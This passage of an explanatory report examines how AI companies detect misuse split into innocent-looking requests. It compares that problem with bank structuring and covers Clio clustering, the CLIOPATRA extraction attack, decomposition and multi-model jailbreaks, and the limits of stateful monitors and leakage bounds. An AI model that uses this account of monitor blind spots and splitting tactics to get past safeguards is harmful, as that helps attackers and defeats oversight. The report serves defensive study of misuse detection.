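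Other American developers have reported similar campaigns. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, and Google published a tracker of such attacks in 2026. In a statement quoted in BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*, OpenAI says it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". It gives translating texts, modifying code and creating a website as examples of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. These requests could be parts of a phishing kit, but BGR notes that OpenAI doesn't explain in detail how its system flags them.

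None of these disclosures includes a false positive rate. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but does not say how many legitimate accounts it banned by mistake.

### Harms that no single request reveals

Some cases in Anthropic's September report are closer to a decomposed jailbreak. One user was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers in ways meant to get around European trade controls. Anthropic calls such activity particularly hard to identify because quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches all seem "individually mundane". The user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the aim of evading the controls. The other requests were much easier to interpret because these briefings were in the same account.

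In another case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of supposedly human characters. Over two weeks in April 2026, the characters exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude. Anthropic often disrupts such accounts through its general measures against account abuse, so it doesn't always need to recognize the harm.

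A third investigation began when a safety classifier blocked a grant application for dangerous virus research. Anthropic traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The classifier had caught one request, and investigators linked the others afterwards. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and was using subscriptions registered to new identities within weeks.

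Investigators usually seem to start from a conspicuous request, a known reseller or an outside tip, then work outwards using account records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as ways Anthropic finds suspicious activity. A campaign that uses new accounts and contains only harmless-looking fragments might never give investigators a starting point.

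### Clio: clustering conversations to find coordinated abuse

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, can find suspicious groups without starting from a known account. *Clio* (2024) describes the system. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Clio computes an embedding of each description and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Another model gives each cluster a title and summary. When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, the system removes small clusters and checks the summaries for private information.

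When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the privacy check, and authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts. They review a suspicious cluster before acting, because the company doesn't punish anyone automatically based on Clio alone.

The *Clio* paper describes three cases. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In the third, Clio flagged heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Some of these requests varied too much for a text-matching search to catch, but they were similar enough in meaning for Clio to group them.

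Clio is therefore well suited to finding many accounts that ask for the same thing. It would probably put requests for different parts of a phishing kit in separate clusters. According to the paper, Clio can miss misuse spread subtly over several requests to different models, and it isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. This lets the monitor analyze different activities together and, according to Anthropic, detect harms such as click farms, which generate fake clicks. The method might suit split tasks better than clustering does, but only if something links the fragments so that they end up in the same summary.

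Clio can also reveal mistakes in other monitors. Anthropic used it to cluster conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged, and found groups of harmless conversations about job applications, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and programming related to security or networks. The last group shows that the false alarms suspected in TwinGate also occur on a real service.

The privacy protections also have weaknesses. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations designed to make it reveal information from another person's chat. The targets were invented medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and what they extracted was almost always correct. The success rate fell as the total number of conversations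 grew.

Anthropic had commissioned an outside audit whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues say the audit didn't consider attackers who both plant conversations and read the published summaries. Their attack targets the research version of Clio. In a safety investigation, privacy depends mainly on who can see the results, because Anthropic has deliberately turned off the other protections.

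### Verified users, resold access and stolen keys

Banks identify every customer before opening an account, but AI companies have mostly reserved identity checks for suspicious accounts and the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic can demand verification when it detects signs of unauthorized resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Only approved partners can use some of its strongest models, such as Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reported that the partners in June 2026 included the US government and approved biology researchers. The public version, Fable, has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

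OpenAI has a similar programme for security work. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and does not approve applications automatically. Asking about intended use resembles a bank asking a new business customer what it does. The answer gives the reviewer a reason to expect certain requests, which a passport alone wouldn't do.

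Resale undermines these checks because a reseller's customers never deal directly with the AI company. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer needs no account, so no company has any requests to link. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

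In Anthropic's biology cases, one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Investigators connected it to a group of banned accounts because its operators had logged in through the same intermediary servers. This method could link the account to the reseller, but it could not show which requests came from the same customer.

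Criminals can also use a legitimate customer's identity. Hackers suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's API key, the code its software uses to access an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Verifying the company's identity would not have revealed who was sending the requests.

### The privacy case against identity checks

People tell chatbots about their health, finances and legal problems, and an identity check can attach a legal name to those conversations. When Anthropic introduced its checks, some users worried that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*.

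Anthropic says it asks for as little information as possible and doesn't use it for training or marketing. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images. Persona must delete the images within limits Anthropic sets.

Botcrawl's *Claude Now Requires ID Verification Through Persona* argues that this only changes who holds the sensitive data, and that many users object to the identity record existing at all. Anthropic's promises cover what the two companies may do with the data, but they can't rule out a breach, and Anthropic makes an exception for valid legal demands.

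If companies check only the users who want dangerous capabilities, most people need never show an ID. Anthropic argues that in advanced biology, a classifier can't reliably tell a beneficial purpose from a harmful one, so the only safe way to offer the strongest capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. This argument is persuasive for a small number of specialized tasks, but much less so for website design or office emails, where checking everyone who might be sending a fragment of a harmful request would mean checking nearly everyone.

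The security benefit of ID checks is also uncertain. The platform operator returned under new identities after being banned, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the new accounts had to pass an ID check, and it hasn't published figures on how many banned users these checks keep out.

### The dispute over keeping requests

A stateful monitor needs a record of earlier requests, but some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company deletes prompts and answers after processing them. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually, so they are stateless monitors.

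When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention for all traffic, even from customers with zero-retention contracts. In a statement quoted in JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, it argued that safeguards for these models have to examine stored usage history instead of judging each request separately. The case of the virus research platform supports this argument. The platform had used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its requests, and its customers could still reach Claude through such services after the bans.

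But hospitals, law firms and banks may have confidentiality duties that rule out even 30 days of retention. In September, less than three months after the launch, Anthropic dropped the requirement, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic described notifying some organizations that they were eligible for a return to zero retention, while its retention rules continued to apply to the others.

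OpenAI had proposed a compromise in August. Under its Private Safety Processing, the content stays on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a limited signal, such as the type and severity of a suspected risk. OpenAI's staff can't read the content even after an alert, but the customer can investigate and choose to share it.

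This could turn a stateless monitor into a stateful one without giving the company a readable archive. OpenAI mentions coordination across accounts among the risks it has in mind, but its description doesn't explain how the system would compare requests from two customers who each control their own data. OpenAI planned to publish the technical details in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that the system doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT users, but zero retention never applied to them.

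### What companies tell each other

An attacker can also split a task between AI companies. The dating-app studio used Claude for its characters, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model to produce profile pictures. Zhipu used a different American company's best model to solve hacking exercises and Claude mainly to grade the answers, so neither AI company had the complete set of requests.

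Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Industry partners that had seen the same actors also helped it attribute some of the February campaigns. For the dating apps, Anthropic published web domains and a network address, which others can look up in their own records. Sharing these indicators reveals less about innocent users than pooling conversations would.

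Shared indicators also describe only people whom a company has already caught. If a campaign looks harmless to every company involved, none of them has an indicator to send. To find it, the companies would have to compare the traffic of users nobody suspects, as the Dutch banks did with payments before they closed their joint monitoring body.

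## What carries over from banks to AI requests, and what does not

A bank looking for split deposits and an AI company looking for split tasks both need events to count, a way to link them, a total, and a threshold for acting. The table compares a bank with an AI service whose users have accounts and with a stream of untraceable AI requests.

| | Bank | AI service with accounts | Untraceable stream |
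|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | Deposit or transfer | Request or session | Request |
| **Identifier** | Verified customer | Account, often unverified | None |
| **Link** | Same customer, or a recorded transfer | Same account, payment method or network address | Similar text |
| **Total** | Dollars | Components obtained, or suspicion scores | Close matches |
| **Threshold** | Legal limit of $10,000 a day | The company's choice | The company's choice |
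| **Pattern** | Money that spreads out and comes together again | Parts of a known attack, or similar activity in many accounts | Texts that seem to share an aim |
| **Labels** | Mules that investigators have confirmed | Accounts that the company has banned | Attacks that researchers have made |
| **Reviewer** | Staff who can question the customer | Staff or a language model with the account's history | A language model with only the text, or nobody |
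| **Sanction** | Report, closed account or prosecution | Refusal or ban | Refusal |

The detection methods transfer fairly well. Magnet compares a total with a threshold, the online monitor gathers related activity for a reviewer, and both caught more attacks than monitors that judged each session alone. Supplying the information these methods need is harder, because an AI company usually knows less than a bank about who is behind an event and what connects it to others, and every later step depends on that knowledge.

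Labels are scarce everywhere, but a bank sometimes learns from the police or the courts whether its suspicions were right. An AI company learns very little from refusing a request because, as Sun and colleagues point out, the refusal doesn't show whether it stopped an attacker or an ordinary user. The attacker, however, learns which requests get through. Across 3,072 simulated settings, attackers who adjusted to the service's refusals had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to one approach.

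Penalties also differ. A structurer risks years in prison, while someone who sends a request through an untraceable stream risks losing one answer and can immediately try again. Sun and colleagues suggest making it harder to create new identities and to make repeated attempts. Banks already make new identities somewhat harder to create, because opening another account means passing another identity check.

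### Money has to arrive somewhere

Searches for smurfing work because the same dollar can't be in two accounts at once and the organizer wants most of the money back. Information is harder to follow. An attacker can share an answer and still have it, or find a missing piece in a textbook. The attacker combines the pieces on a computer the AI company can't see.

Isak and Dressman contrast collecting answers from a chatbot with attacking a software project, where someone introduces a security flaw through a series of harmless-looking changes. The project's owner can read all the changes together because they end up in the project's code, whereas only the attacker has all the chatbot's answers.

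Magnet tries to reconstruct that collection by recording which components the service has supplied. This record is a reasonable substitute for a sum of money if experts have listed the components and the attacker keeps one account. But it shows only the minimum the attacker has. Someone with three of five components on record may have found the other two elsewhere, in which case the attack is already complete.

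The AI company has one advantage over a bank, which is that its monitor needs to stop only one essential piece of a split request, provided the attacker can't get that piece anywhere else. A phishing kit, for example, is of little use without a login page. If a bank turns away one of eight $7,500 deposits, the other $52,500 is still in the banking system.

Sun and colleagues calculated what this would cost innocent users. They assume that the monitor knows which piece each request would supply but can't distinguish an attacker from an innocent person who wants the same piece, and that the attacker gets one attempt. The cheapest way to stop a task is then to block the piece that the fewest innocent people want. If *D* is the number of innocent requests the monitor must block to stop every task this way, and it blocks only *B* of them on average, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee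 is

success rate = 1 − *B*/*D*

This holds until *B* reaches *D*, when the success rate is zero. Their 91 programming tasks had 365 pieces, about four each. If each piece also had one innocent request, stopping all 91 tasks would mean blocking 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or 25%. Blocking half as many would stop half the tasks. Stopping a task with a piece that hardly anyone else wants would block far fewer innocent requests, which suggests that monitors should concentrate on unusual pieces.

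### Measuring what an answer gives away

A company could also try to measure the information an attacker gains from its model's answers. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that safety tests focus too much on whether any single answer is forbidden. A filter could judge every answer correctly and still fail, because an attacker can work out dangerous knowledge from enough harmless facts.

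Their measure compares the attacker's beliefs before and after the exchange. Suppose a dangerous question has one right answer. If the attacker gives it a probability of *p* beforehand and *p*′ afterwards, the leaked information is

leakage = *p*′ × log(*p*′/*p*)

The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown, and multiplying by *p*′ gives less weight to growth that leaves the attacker unsure. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold. With natural logarithms, the first leaks 1.98 units and the second only 0.02. This makes sense because the second attacker is still very unsure.

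Adding up separate judgements can underestimate how much a set of answers leaks. In an invented example, three answers raise an attacker's belief from 10% to 20%, then to 40%, then to 90%. If a company scores each answer against what the attacker knew just before it, the leaks are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.73 units, or 1.15 in total. Measuring the three answers together gives 1.98, so the company would underestimate the leak by about 40%.

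Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea with 744 multiple-choice questions from WMDP that safety filters had flagged as dangerous. A small model could ask a larger model protected by filters up to six simpler questions. On average, this leaked more information than an established automated jailbreak, and the filters flagged fewer of the requests. It also worked against a version of the larger model that the researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge. Splitting did not always help, since some of the original questions asked for a single fact and probably could not be divided well.

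To limit the total leak, a company could cap the expected leakage of each answer at a small amount, ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that *k* answers then leak at most

*k*ε + an extra term for how the answers depend on one another

The result applies to a safeguard with no memory of earlier answers. If the extra term is zero, the limits add up just as deposits do. To keep the total below 1 unit, six answers could leak about 0.17 each, but a thousand answers could leak only 0.001 each. Without identifiers, a company can't count an attacker's requests or put a ceiling on *k*, so no fixed allowance per answer is safe.

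The cap also limits what innocent users can learn. Users whose questions have little to do with the dangerous one can still learn a lot, so someone who wants a recipe may not notice any difference. But if the dangerous answer would also answer an innocent chemistry student's question, the student may learn little more than ε from each reply. The exception is a reply that helps the student while making the attacker more confident of something harmless, which would be hard to arrange.

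The approach borrows from differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can learn much about one person in the data. People developed it after finding that removing names from a dataset did not protect privacy, because others could identify people by combining the remaining details. Glukhov and colleagues see the same mistake in AI safety. Adding noise may carry over less well than this lesson, because a slightly wrong population figure is still useful, but a small random error can make a computer program useless.

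No company could calculate this leakage for all its live traffic, because it would have to know what each attacker wanted to find out and what they already believed. The theory is most useful for explaining why a safeguard that limits what attackers can infer must also withhold knowledge from innocent people who need the same facts.

### Pieces that no single company can see

Even a perfect measure of leakage would cover only answers from one company's models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who combine a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that is easier to misuse. In one test, the attacker had the strong model write an ordinary, secure program, then had the weak model add a security flaw.

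Across 300 combinations of program and flaw, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. The improvement was smaller for Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help from Claude 3 Opus. Another AI model judged the results, and all these models are now badly out of date, so the exact percentages matter less than how the work was divided.

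The strong model's maker would see one request for secure code and one harmless answer. It would have no second request to link it to, and reading the answer more carefully would not help. This is a more serious problem than an attacker using many accounts, because even knowing who owned every account would not solve it.

Each bank also sees only part of a customer's activity when the customer uses several banks. But when money moves between two banks, both have a record, and so does the payment system that connects them. No equivalent system records what passes between an AI company's model and a model on someone's own computer. Isak and Dressman sent all the pieces of a task to models from the same family, and they expect attacks using several families to succeed more often.

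An AI company could reasonably reply that it is responsible only for help the attacker couldn't get from a weaker model, which Brown and colleagues measure as misuse uplift. It could then ignore the easy pieces and watch the difficult ones. This might work in advanced biology, where few people ask the difficult questions, but it would not have worked in the test by Jones and colleagues, where the difficult piece was a well-written program, which many innocent customers want.

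### A transfer is a record, but similarity is a guess

A bank searching its ledger for smurfing knows that A paid B, though it may misunderstand why. A monitor that links requests by their text can be wrong about whether they are linked at all. Better software can reduce these mistakes only up to a point. Sun and colleagues prove that embeddings, summaries and risk scores can't distinguish their two scenarios with identical records, because processing the records adds no evidence about who combines the answers outside the service.

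Investigators successfully use inferred links, such as those from the shared-spending rule for Bitcoin. That rule has a technical basis, because spending from an address requires its secret key, but nothing comparable links two people who ask about the same subject.

The more requests a monitor stores, the more chances it has to guess wrong. As an illustration, suppose any two unrelated requests have a probability *p* of 2 in a billion of looking like parts of the same task. If the matches are independent, a new request has a chance of

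1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

of falsely matching at least one of *N* stored requests. The table gives the results for a service that receives 10 million requests a day.

| Stored requests | Time covered | At least one false match | At least three false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.4 hours | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 300 million | 30 days | 45% | 2% |
| 1 billion | 100 days | 86% | 32% |

A monitor with an acceptable false positive rate over two hours could therefore be unusable over a month. The company could require greater similarity before counting a match. To keep the chance of a false match at 0.2% with a billion stored requests, it would have to reduce *p* to 2 in a trillion. But fragments of the same task may resemble each other only loosely, so a stricter threshold would miss more campaigns. Requiring several matches also lowers recall, as TwinGate's developers found.

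Independence is a strong assumption, because real requests cluster by subject. For the same average *p*, clustering would reduce the share of requests with at least one false match. Those errors would fall mostly on people who ask about popular subjects, which on a service for programmers could include computer security. Merging similar stored requests, as TwinGate does, should also reduce false matches.

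Linking requests by their text also means that a stranger's request can affect whether the service answers yours. TwinGate tested an attacker who planted requests designed to get other people's later requests blocked. The false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%, even though the attacker knew exactly what the innocent users would ask. This is reassuring about deliberate interference, but chance matches would still increase as the history of requests grows.

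Accounts can help even if the attacker has no lasting identity. Sun and colleagues considered a monitor that blocks certain requests from new users. If the innocent people who wanted the same pieces as attackers all had recognizable histories, this monitor could stop every attack by blocking about 0.8% of their requests. If every innocent user also looked new, it would have to block 17.5%. The US Treasury's idea of higher cash-reporting thresholds for established customers rests on similar reasoning.

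These figures assume that the attacker tries each piece only once and that the monitor knows exactly what each request would provide. In the more favourable case, when the monitor could block at most 1% of innocent requests, 37% of attacks succeeded with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The accounts of honest users are useful evidence, but they can't replace a limit on how often an unknown user may try.

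### Innocent people split tasks too

Splitting deposits to avoid a cash report is an offence even if the money was obtained legally, but splitting a task into smaller requests is a normal way to use AI. A programmer may ask for one function at a time, and a coding agent may give parts of a job to other agents. The fact that someone has split a task is therefore almost no evidence that the task is harmful.

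This matters because innocent requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, almost all of them innocent, and its monitor has roughly TwinGate's error rates. A false positive rate of 0.2% gives about 20,000 false flags a day. If 100 campaigns are under way and the monitor catches 76% of them, flagging each one once, only 76 flags are correct, or about one in 260.

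US financial institutions together file about 19,000 suspicious activity reports per business day, which is fewer than the number of flags this one service would have to check each day. At five minutes each, the checks would take more than 200 people working eight-hour days. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00076% of requests.

The result depends heavily on the number of campaigns, which nobody knows. With 1,000 campaigns instead of 100, about one flag in 27 would be correct. The share of correct flags would also rise if the monitor flagged several requests from each campaign, but TwinGate's recall figure doesn't show whether this happens.

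A second check could reduce the false flags to a manageable number. If a reviewer dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones, about 200 false and 68 correct flags would remain, so about one in four would be correct. But the hardest false flags to dismiss would be those on innocent people who want the same thing as attackers, and the reviewer could not question anonymous senders.

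The legal difference is also smaller than it first appears, because a bank also needs some further sign of intent before it has to report a series of deposits. An AI company could look for similar signs. A user who asks for a complete phishing kit, is refused and then asks for its parts resembles a bank customer who takes back some cash after hearing that the deposit requires a form. This sequence could be much better evidence of intent than the split itself, but the company can use it only if it can link the refused request to the later ones.

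Attackers' fragments also don't always look innocent. In Brown and colleagues' BSD test, GPT-5 left about half the fragments unanswered, even though the attacker had split the questions to avoid refusals. Real attackers may leave similar clues, especially when the subject is so specialized that even one part of the task is unusual. But the same caution could lead a model to turn away innocent biologists.

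### An answer cannot be recalled

A bank's report can still be useful weeks after the deposit. An AI company that recognizes a campaign after several weeks can ban the accounts, but the attacker will still have the answers.

Having to decide immediately also makes the company block more innocent requests. Sun and colleagues compared two ideal monitors that knew exactly which piece each request would provide. One could examine the complete record before choosing which requests to block, while the other had to decide on each request as it arrived. To stop every attack, the first had to block 17.1% of innocent requests for the same pieces, and the second had to block 22.4%.

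A monitor that checks the model's answers instead of the users' requests still has little time to act, because chatbots usually display an answer as they write it. Waiting for the complete text delays the reply, and checking it along the way may let the user read the beginning before the monitor blocks the rest.

The delay can matter a lot in a cyberattack. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that an ordinary monitor typically detected attacks split within one conversation while the agent was still gaining access to the target. When the attack was spread across separate sessions, the agents could carry out essentially all of it before the monitor detected it. Their stateful monitor detected the attack sooner, which reduces the harm but can still leave the attacker with many useful results.

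Many harmful agent tasks take several steps, which gives a monitor some time to act. In one example from Pramod and colleagues, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that stopped the agent between those messages could prevent at least part of the harm. That interval was unusually long, as the median in their split tasks was 10 messages. A monitor has no such interval when a user needs only one last fact.

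An AI company can also control what an agent does with an answer. Sun and colleagues suggest restricting the agent's tools, permitting only particular actions, or running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. These measures could prevent an agent from using a stolen password even if the monitor failed to detect the campaign. They do not help once a person has copied the answer and left the service.

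Late detection still has some value. The company can close the accounts, warn possible victims and use the case to train its monitor. If it knows who the users are, it can also report them to the police, much as a bank reports customers suspected of structuring to the government. If the requests were untraceable, the company could still learn from them, but it would have no accounts to close or names to report.
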